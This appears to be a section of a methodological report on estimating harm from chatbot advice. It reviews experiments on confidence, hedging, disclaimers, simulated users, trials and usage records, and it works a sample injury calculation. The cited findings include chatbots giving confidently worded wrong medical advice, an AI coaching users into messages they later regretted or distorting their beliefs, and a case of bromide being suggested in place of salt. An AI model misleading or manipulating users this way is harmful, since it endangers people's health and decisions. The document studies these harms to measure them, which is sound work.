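In judge-advisor experiments, Sniezek and Van Swol found that people follow more confident advisers more. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the advisers in those experiments gave their real level of confidence, and that the more confident ones tended to be right more often. Advisers also earned more when the person they advised was right, so they had a reason to be honest. Following confident advice was therefore sensible, and the results can't show what happens when the confidence is misplaced.

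Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, separated confidence from accuracy. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who had each judged the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. Both advisers picked the right direction equally often, but one gave more extreme probabilities than their record justified. The other was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The advisers' confidence also affected how many stocks students thought each had got right.

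Not everyone prefers highly confident advisers. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who thought more reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

### When mistakes become visible

Sounding confident can make someone less credible once people see an error. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. Forty-eight students read a transcript in which a witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. They found the sure witness more credible, except when the testimony contained a mistake about when a thief had left a room, in which case they found the uncertain witness more credible. In a second experiment, 103 people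 judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day, and then they favoured the unconfident one.

These were ratings of credibility, so they don't measure how much people relied on the advice. Sah and colleagues did measure this. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate five strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures then named a ten-pound range, and was either 85 to 100% sure of it or 25 to 35% sure. Some advisers were always right and others were always wrong.

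| What participants could learn about the adviser's accuracy | Weight given to a confident adviser | Weight given to an unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| How accurate each piece of advice was, for a small price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| How accurate each piece of advice was, for free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. When participants could learn nothing, they gave wrong advice about as much weight as right advice (0.79 and 0.77). The weights are unusually high, partly because the advisers had seen better pictures, so the ratios between the columns are more useful than the weights themselves.

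Confident advice also discouraged checking. When people had to give up a lottery ticket to see information about their adviser's accuracy, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. For a chatbot user, checking might mean phoning a pharmacist or waiting for an appointment, so most wrong answers about health probably belong in the table's first two rows. Code that fails to run is closer to the last row, because the programmer sees the mistake at once.

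*The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* reports that people who never learned the right answers still judged an adviser by how often it agreed with opinions they held confidently. This worked when their errors were independent of the adviser's, but it distorted their trust when both made the same errors. A chatbot that repeats a popular misconception may therefore gain credibility with people who already believe it.

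### The gap between a model's confidence and its wording

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these partly indicate which answers are right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches users. In its experiments, 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all since superseded, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

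For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one more likely to be correct only 59 to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People also tended to think the models were more accurate than they were.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. They ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 57% of the time with a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [B]". This fits Yaniv's theory that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it. A developer who makes answers longer should therefore check whether users follow wrong answers more often.

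Steyvers and colleagues also tested wording that matched the model's probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared only on doubtful answers. People became better at judging which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right only 33% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they had nothing better to replace it with. A hedge helps a user like Joan, who can ask someone else, more than it helps a user with no other source of advice.

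### How often models hedge when they are wrong

Hedges can reduce harm only if they appear on wrong answers, and often they don't. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with publicly available weights. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a key detail. The models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Most of the other wrong answers were plain statements, and only 2.1% of all wrong answers used words like "definitely".

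The share of wrong answers that contained no hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super, so an analyst should measure it for the product being assessed. The models were told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

The exact phrase matters too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 responses. Even so, the range is wide enough that an analyst shouldn't treat all hedges as equal.

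*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person and impersonal hedges in an experiment with 404 people. The first-person hedge "I'm not sure, but…" made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

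Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They showed 210 people in Britain recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1, an AI model that is no longer current, chose and placed one. The model chose the right piece only 36% of the time in these recordings. Most participants couldn't see the board, so they had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept each move.

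| AI's message | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 79% |
| With an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model had reported more uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

The third row shows what hedges could achieve if a developer knew which answers were wrong. The last row is more realistic, because no developer knows this. The model's reported uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes, and some hedges were attached to right moves. People accepted 87% of those moves without the hedge and 49% with it, although this comparison covers only 13 moves. Compared with the description alone, the realistic hedges reduced acceptance of right moves more than acceptance of wrong ones, but neither reduction was statistically reliable. All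 these figures measure intentions, because people's choices did not change the game.

Adding the description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. It gave participants a fact, such as the colour of the piece, that they could compare with the instruction. A medicines chatbot could do something similar by stating which stage of pregnancy its answer assumes. Models rarely state such assumptions unprompted. When Sadi and colleagues left out a key detail, only 5.7% of the models' attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

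Numerical confidence scores have a similar limitation. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described by Poelitz and colleagues, people followed an AI more often when it displayed a high confidence score than when it displayed a low one. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Citations can even make people more likely to follow wrong advice. The dermatology doctors usually abandoned a right answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one.

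### Why warnings reduce the uptake of good advice too

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to reduce over-reliance in a randomised experiment. Their 400 American participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers chose the advice so that half of GPT-4o's answers to the logic questions were wrong.

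One group saw ordinary answers. A second saw the same answers with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A third saw answers with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work it out. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions after first choosing a different one.

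| Version of the advice | Switched to wrong advice | Switched to right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 56% | 66% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 52% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 58% |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but highlighting and leaving out the answer also seemed to reduce the uptake of right advice. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the uptake of right advice by the uptake of wrong advice. Only the disclaimer reliably improved this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62. That result is fragile because it is one of 36 comparisons and they did not correct for the number of comparisons.

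Nothing, including the disclaimer, improved the ratio for the jars. Leaving out the final answer reduced the share of people who moved at all toward harmful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved toward helpful advice from 91% to 67%.

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. Unless it prompts users to check, it can only make them less willing to act on any answer. The resulting loss of good actions is easy to miss in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, because most chatbots are right far more often than that. Suppose 1,000 users receive advice that contradicts their plans, and 2% of it is wrong. If highlighting had the same effect as on the logic questions, 20 × 18% = 3.6 fewer people would follow wrong advice and 980 × 14% = 137 fewer would follow right advice. The highlighting would be worthwhile only if each harmful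 action did at least about 38 times as much damage as the loss of a good one. The 14-point fall could be partly chance, but even a two-point fall would mean nearly 20 fewer good actions.

A disclaimer's effect may also fade. Bo and colleagues' participants saw it four times, while a regular user might see it thousands of times and stop noticing it. Moving it may not help. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey, found that a disclaimer's position made no detectable difference to how much people said it influenced them.

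*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found a more hopeful result among ASHAs, who are community health workers in India. They accepted 61.7% of a chatbot's wrong answers in cases where the right course was unclear. When the chatbot framed its advice as a matter of authority, they accepted only 7.1% of wrong answers and still followed 88.9% of right ones. No other cue in this section separated good advice from bad so well. But the 7.1% could represent just one wrong answer accepted out of 14, so a developer should repeat the test before relying on it.

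### Entering a confidence cue in the estimate

The analyst should sort the wrong answers by how sure they sound, then multiply each group by its own uptake:

wrong-advice uptake = (share worded confidently × uptake of confident wrong answers) + (share hedged × uptake of hedged wrong answers)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers. It words 80 of them confidently, and users follow 70% of those. It hedges the other 20, and users follow 40% of those. Users follow 64 wrong answers in total (80 × 70% + 20 × 40%). If the chatbot hedged all 100, they would follow 40.

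Estimating harm requires knowing what share of the wrong answers are hedged, and the overall rate of hedging doesn't show this. Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong and 120 are hedged, and users act on 40% of wrong answers that are hedged and 70% of those that aren't. If the first chatbot hedges all its wrong answers and the second hedges only right ones, users act on 40 wrong answers from the first and 70 from the second.

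The analyst also has to count what users do with the right answers. Suppose the same chatbot gives 900 right answers, and users follow 75% of the confident ones and 45% of the hedged ones.

| Where the chatbot hedges | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers acted on | Right answers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 20 | 100 | 64 | 645 |
| On every answer | 100 | 900 | 40 | 405 |
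| Using a weak signal of error | 60 | 400 | 52 | 555 |
| Using a strong signal of error | 80 | 90 | 46 | 648 |

Hedging all advice prevents 24 harmful actions but also 240 sound ones, so it reduces total harm only if a harmful action does more than ten times as much damage as losing a sound one. That may be true for some questions about medicines. But the right answer may be a warning, and a woman who reads "I'm not sure, but you should probably avoid ibuprofen" may be more likely to take it than if the warning were not hedged.

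The weak signal in the table is about as good as the reported uncertainty of the models that Poelitz and colleagues tested. Hedging based on it loses 7.5 sound actions for each harmful one prevented, only slightly better than hedging everything. With the strong signal, the developer prevents 18 harmful actions and loses no sound ones overall. Improving the signal is therefore worth more than adding hedges. The table's figures also depend on users responding to each hedge the same way, however common hedges are. If "I'm not sure" appeared on every answer, many users would probably learn to ignore it, and the number of wrong answers acted on would rise back above 40.

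An analyst without data on a product's wording can multiply the uptake of confident wrong answers by about 0.65 to estimate the uptake of hedged ones. In the experiment with photographs, participants gave unconfident advisers 0.65 times as much weight as confident ones when checking was impossible, and 0.70 times as much when it cost something. In the puzzle experiment, hedges on wrong moves multiplied acceptance by 0.58 when the researchers chose where to put them, and by 0.72 when their placement was based on the model's uncertainty. These studies measured different things, so a range of 0.4 to 1 is sensible. The low end allows for strong phrases like "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and the high end for hedges that users don't notice.

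For most current chatbots, this adjustment is small. If the earlier starting value of 65% for wrong-advice uptake describes answers without hedges, hedged wrong answers would have an uptake of 65% × 0.65 = 42%. If a chatbot hedges a quarter of its wrong answers, as the models in *Wrong with Confidence* did, its overall uptake for wrong advice is (75% × 65%) + (25% × 42%) = 59%. A figure measured on the product's own wrong answers already reflects their usual wording, so the developer needs to adjust it only when planning to change that wording.

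## Testing the estimate on people, simulated users and usage records

The starting values and adjustments in the last five sections come from experiments on other products, so a developer should test its estimate before relying on it. The developer can watch people use the product, test it with simulated users, or search usage records for signs of what real users did.

### Where correct answers get lost

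In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in Britain imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they based their choice on.

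The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (all since superseded) or a control group with no chatbot. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, reading the whole scenario alone, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
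| The model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone, but mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with participants. One reason is that participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

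The second loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

*SymptomAI* (2026), a study of another chatbot for assessing symptoms, attributes the fall in accuracy largely to incomplete or misleading information from users, but that explains only part of it. Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition and by at least 34 afterwards. A chatbot that asked better questions could recover much of the first loss but might do little about the second.

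Of the participants who saw a relevant condition, at most about half named one (34.5 ÷ 69). The uptake of right information may be lower still, because some of them may have thought of the condition themselves. Bean and colleagues don't report how often participants followed wrong advice, but they have published the conversations. Clinicians could mark the wrong recommendations in them and count how many participants followed each one, which would cost far less than a new trial.

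The conversations also show why testers should measure the rate of harmful advice on messages that users write. Bean says in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that "very, very small words make very big differences." Two participants with the headache scenario, which described bleeding around the brain, reported almost the same symptoms to GPT-4o. It told one to rest in a dark room. It correctly told the other, the only one to say that the headache came on suddenly, to go to an emergency department.

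### What the control group shows about the baseline

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the people without a chatbot did.

The groups hardly differed in their choice of what to do next, which matters more for harm. Across the whole study, people chose the right course of action 43% of the time, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. People using search engines made about as many wrong decisions as chatbot users, so an evaluator who counted every wrong decision by a chatbot user as harm from the chatbot would greatly overestimate that harm.

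However, the study doesn't show that the added harm was zero. With 600 answers in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, or 50,000 decisions in every million. Two groups can also be equally accurate but suffer different amounts of harm, because choosing self-care for a brain haemorrhage and choosing an ambulance for a cold each count as one wrong answer. An analyst should therefore weight each mistake by its severity before subtracting the baseline.

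AI summaries were not yet common in search results in 2024, but a control group told to search as usual now would often read them. To estimate total harm, researchers repeating the study would need to keep AI answers out of the control group's search results.

### Repeats with newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human participants and models from 2026. The closest study is a larger trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine. According to Veeva's listing, the researchers planned to compare participants' decisions with their first guesses, as in a judge-advisor experiment.

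Tests of newer models working alone can update the rate of harmful advice in the formula, but they can't replace repeating the study with people because they don't measure uptake. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on 17 medical scenarios and found that the test's format affected how often they seemed to fail. The SymptomAI study was more realistic because people discussed their own symptoms with the chatbot, and its suggestions were compared with diagnoses they later reported receiving from a professional.

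Newer models would probably reduce the first loss, since they make fewer medical mistakes and can ask for missing details. It is much less certain that users would choose better among the suggestions. Until somebody tests this, a developer shouldn't apply the 2024 percentages to a current product. It should still measure both losses.

### Why test scores didn't predict what people did

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted their results. They first gave the models 236 multiple-choice medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

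The second test replaced the human participants with simulated users. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Both figures are well above those for the human participants.

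The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. Each combination of chatbot and scenario had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Real people's choices varied much more. A developer relying on these simulations could conclude that a product was perfectly safe for one problem and useless for another, when real users would have mixed results with both.

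The simulations also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients' accuracy in choosing a course of action was 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, real people's accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher on average, depending on the chatbot. Simulated patients' accuracy in naming conditions had no relationship to real people's.

### When a simulated user is worth using

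Despite these results, simulated users have advantages. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight and repeat them for every new version of a model, whereas uplift trials can take more than a year, by which time the models they tested are out of date. Simulated users can't be hurt, so researchers can test advice that they could never give to people, such as advice to stop taking insulin. They can also simulate many cases of a mistake that is rare in real use.

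These advantages matter only if simulated users behave like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave all their information at the start. When the AI made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly, while real people were more likely to push back. As a result, the AI succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

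Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour by comparing how common it is in the two groups:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of the two values) ÷ (simulated value + human value)

For example, if real users express doubt in 20% of messages and simulated users in 5%, the similarity is 100 × 2 × 5 ÷ 25 = 40. The overall index averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how often tasks succeed and one for how users rate the conversation. Groups of real people compared with each other scored 92.7. The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models were not reliably better. Four models trained to imitate people or users scored 46.9 to 67.2.

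A high score on this index would not be enough to justify using a simulator in a harm estimate, because none of the six parts measures how often users act on wrong advice. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for simulated users of search systems, points out that the requirements for a simulator depend on its purpose. A simulator used to estimate harm has to predict how often users act on wrong advice.

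A developer could test the simulator by adjusting it to match some human experiments and then using it to predict the results of others. For instance, it should reproduce how much more often people choose the worse fund when a chatbot promotes it, and how a disclaimer changes how often people follow the advice. At least some of the experiments should be unpublished, because a language model's training data may include the results of famous ones, and the model could repeat those without being able to predict new results.

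The simulator should also reproduce the variety of human responses, because one with the right average could still misestimate harm that begins at a danger point, as the example of the savers showed. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) offers a way to check this variety by sorting real and simulated behaviour into clusters and comparing how common each cluster is.

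Even if a simulator passes these tests, researchers can check it against people only for advice that is safe to give them, so its predictions about stopping insulin are still guesses based on milder cases. For now, simulated users are most useful for finding problems in a product and choosing which versions to test on people. An uptake figure from a simulator alone should go into the estimate only as one value in a range that also includes full uptake.

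### Running a trial when the advice could hurt someone

Researchers can't give people dangerous medical advice to see who follows it, and each safer method leaves out something that matters for the estimate.

The simplest test is to give people invented scenarios and ask what they would do. An early example is *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore and colleagues, 2018), in which 54 people put medical questions to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and said what action they would take. Participants completed only 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of those, they reported an action that could have caused harm, including 27 in which it could have caused death. The 49 are 29% of the completed tasks but only 12% of all tasks, so the apparent risk depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Voice assistants of that time often failed to answer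 at all, so these percentages don't apply to current chatbots.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that invented scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Participants also know only what is in the scenario, whereas a real patient can notice a new symptom or remember what happened last time.

Researchers can attach a small payment to people's choices, as in the experiments on funds and films, so that participants do more than state what they would do. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in their test with impossible uses for a household object that a bonus would depend partly on their answers, but paid everyone the full $4. This method measures a real choice between accepting and rejecting wrong advice, but a few dollars can't reproduce the fear of losing a pension or the temptation to skip an unpleasant treatment.

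Researchers usually have to hide that some of the advice is wrong, because people who expect mistakes will look for them. In the experiment with dermatology doctors, Chanda and colleagues described the study as an evaluation of a decision-support tool and didn't mention the errors. They also left out questions for which the AI cited more than five passages, to limit how much the doctors had to read. That was reasonable, but doctors at work may face longer lists of sources and check fewer of them.

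Filtering lets researchers study real problems, as in the British trial of personal advice, but it prevents them from measuring how often people follow wrong advice. Doctors can do the filtering instead of AI. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every conversation and could stop it under rules set in advance. They never had to stop one, although they corrected or added to up to six. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%. The study also had no comparison group.

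When participants see wrong advice, researchers have to correct it afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who dropped out, and let them withdraw their data. The correction has to reach participants before they can act on the advice outside the study, so researchers never learn who would have acted on it. Researchers should also ask the original question again after the correction, and ideally a few days later, because some people may remember the advice but forget that it was wrong.

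No single method measures the uptake of harmful advice in real life, but a developer can combine two of them:

wrong-advice uptake ≈ real-life uptake of sound advice × (staged uptake of wrong advice ÷ staged uptake of sound advice)

Suppose records show that 50% of a product's users follow its sound advice. In the experiment on used cars, people followed 61% of wrong advice and 72% of right advice, so they followed wrong advice 0.85 times as often. Applying that ratio to the product gives an estimate that 42% of its users would follow wrong advice (50% × 0.85). This assumes that people are equally good at rejecting wrong advice in both settings. The true figure would be lower if users at home had time to ask someone else, and higher if the wrong advice was what they wanted to hear.

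The trial also needs enough people to estimate uptake precisely. If true uptake is about 60%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 people who receive wrong advice. Measuring the baseline requires a second group that doesn't receive the advice. If 35% of that group would take the harmful action anyway, measuring the difference between the groups to within 5 points takes about 720 people in each.

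### What usage records reveal about action

A company's usage records contain real problems and unplanned mistakes, which trials lack. But most conversations end before the user does anything, so the records rarely show what happened next.

Sharma and colleagues looked for exceptions in the 1.5 million conversations with Claude that they studied. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that the AI drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it. In another 50 or so, people had acted on distorted beliefs, for example by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of them still held the beliefs, so a search for regret would miss many of the most serious cases.

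User ratings are also a poor warning sign. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. An average across all conversations can also hide higher rates in some topics. Software development made up about 40% of use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations had such potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

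An estimate of uptake from usage records can be too low or too high, depending on the denominator. Suppose 1,000 users receive a harmful answer and 600 act on it. Only 40 come back and mention what they did, and 30 of those acted on the answer. Dividing 30 by all 1,000 users gives an uptake of 3%, while dividing it by the 40 who came back gives 75%. The true figure is 60%, but it can't be calculated from the records.

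Asking users directly can reduce this problem. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a symptom checker, partly by how well users' plans to seek care matched the recommendation. This measures users' intentions but doesn't show whether they saw a doctor.

A developer that finds a batch of harmful answers in its records should warn the users who received them, and it can use the same message to ask what they have already done in response. It can also phone a random sample of them to check whether the people who reply to the message differ from those who don't. This is one of the few ethical ways to measure how often people act on harmful advice in real life, because the developer didn't give the advice on purpose.

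### What incident reports add

Incident reports describe cases in which somebody acted on AI advice. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

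The case shows that a person can follow unusual advice for months, even when it takes effort. It can't show how many people read similar advice and ignored it, because nobody writes reports about them. Incidents also become outdated quickly. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none made the same mistake, although they left out other things.

Larger collections have the same gap. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. They counted a report as over-reliance only if all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI without adequate checking. The yearly number of such reports rose between 2015 and 2025, but this could be because more people used AI or journalists took more interest in it. The database is also more likely to include public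 events that are easy to connect to an AI, such as lawyers citing invented court cases, than a private decision to stay at home with chest pain.

An analyst should use incident reports to find kinds of harm that the estimate leaves out and to judge how severe they are. Dividing the number of reports by the number of users does not measure uptake or expected harm.

### Why uptake changes over time

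A measured uptake figure can become outdated even if the product's answers don't get worse. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the share of wrong advice that users act on rises from 30% to 60% because they have learned to trust it. In a million conversations, users act on wrong advice in 6,000 before the change (20,000 × 30%) and 6,000 afterwards (10,000 × 60%). The added harm is therefore unchanged if the chance of injury, its severity and the baseline stay the same.

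How likely higher uptake is to cancel out the benefit of fewer errors depends on where uptake starts. Uptake can't exceed 100%, so if it is already 65%, halving the number of errors must reduce harmful actions by at least 23%. Higher uptake can cancel out the whole benefit of halving errors only if it starts at 50% or lower, as it probably does for advice that takes effort to follow.

Uptake can also rise even if users don't change, because developers tend to fix the most obvious mistakes first, which people were most likely to reject. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 users absurd answers, which 20% follow, and another 50 users plausible but wrong answers, which 60% follow. Overall uptake is 40%, and 40 people act. If the developer removes all the absurd answers, errors halve and uptake rises to 60%. However, 30 people still act, so harmful actions fall by only a quarter.

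Users also change over time. Over the five days of Akbulut and colleagues' personalisation study of September 2026, participants' stated uptake rose by about a third of the typical day-to-day variation in a person's answers. Participants also came to feel closer to the chatbot and to reveal more about themselves.

By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking humans had fallen among people whose chatbot either wasn't personalised or remembered earlier conversations. If this decline lasts, fewer users will mention a chatbot's answer to someone like Joan's pharmacist, and more wrong answers will go unchallenged. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show that using one caused the change.

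The study is also weak evidence that people accept wrong advice more often the longer they use a chatbot. Participants saw the impossible suggestions only once, on the last day, so there was no earlier result to compare. About 10% of those who started the five sessions dropped out, and the analysis covers only people who finished. Those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave, so the results may describe only people who were willing to keep using it. Users could also accept less wrong advice over time if they discover serious mistakes.

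Trends in usage records are even harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether the AI had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people had started giving feedback.

A developer can separate some of these causes by giving the same staged test, with the same wrong answers, to two groups at regular intervals. One group should be the same people each time, which shows how individuals change with experience. The other should be a new random sample of current users each time, which also reflects changes in who uses the product. After each major update, the developer should add a sample of the new model's mistakes, because the old test can't show whether the remaining errors have become more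 convincing.

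## A complete estimate with its uncertainty

Suppose a developer wants to know how many additional injuries a health chatbot causes through harmful advice. The chatbot has 1,000,000 users, and each has one conversation of about 20 minutes. For simplicity, every injury counts the same.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users who meet potentially harmful advice | 0.96% | Borrowed from the British trial of personal advice |
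| Wrong-advice uptake | 60% | Borrowed from the experiments on used cars and funds, and rounded |
| People who would take equally harmful action without the AI | 25% of those who meet the advice | Invented |
| Chance that the harmful action injures | 2% | Invented |

At a rate of 0.96%, 9,600 users meet harmful advice.

| Step | Calculation | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on the advice | 9,600 × 2% | 192 |
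| 60% act on it | 9,600 × 60% × 2% | 115 |
| The same people without the AI | 9,600 × 25% × 2% | 48 |
| Added by the AI | 115 − 48 | 67 |

The calculation assumes that the 2,400 people who would have taken the harmful action anyway still take it after the chatbot encourages them. The advice therefore changes the behaviour of 3,360 of the other 7,200, or 47%. In the fund experiment, the chatbot reversed 46% of good choices, so the borrowed and invented figures are at least consistent with that result.

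The 0.96% represents 22 of 2,302 people, so allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4%. It covers people who discussed careers, relationships and hobbies as well as health. Luettgau and colleagues reviewed only the messages that their filter flagged, so the figure leaves out any harmful message the filter missed.

Other studies give much higher figures because they count different things. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 52 to 62% of people with health conversations, depending on the country, had received at least one high-risk answer. But those figures cover each person's whole ChatGPT history, in some cases three years of it, rather than one conversation. Using 55% in the calculation would give 3,850 added injuries, but this would be a mistake unless the analyst also replaced the 2% chance of injury with one for high-risk answers.

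### Varying the inputs

Suppose uptake could be anywhere from 30% to 75%, and the chance of injury anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. The extremes are:

lowest: 9,600 × (30% − 25%) × 0.5% = 2 added injuries

highest: 9,600 × (75% − 25%) × 5% = 240 added injuries

The highest result is 100 times the lowest. The chance of injury accounts for a factor of ten, and uptake accounts for another factor of ten. Uptake itself varies only 2.5-fold, from 30% to 75%, but subtracting the baseline of 25 points from each end leaves 5% and 50%, which makes the uncertainty about added harm tenfold.

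The same error has a larger effect on the estimate of added harm as the baseline approaches uptake. If uptake is 60%, an error of 5 percentage points changes the added harm by 14% when the baseline is 25%, but by half when the baseline is 50%.

A trial with a comparison group, described in the previous section, avoids much of this by measuring the difference directly. If it measured the 35-point gap to within 5 points, the result at a 2% chance of injury would be between 58 and 77.

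### Using distributions instead of end points

Results near either end of the range of 2 to 240 are unlikely, because both inputs would have to be at their limits at once, but the range alone doesn't show this. EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, wants its assessments to state "what range of outcomes is possible, and how probable they are".

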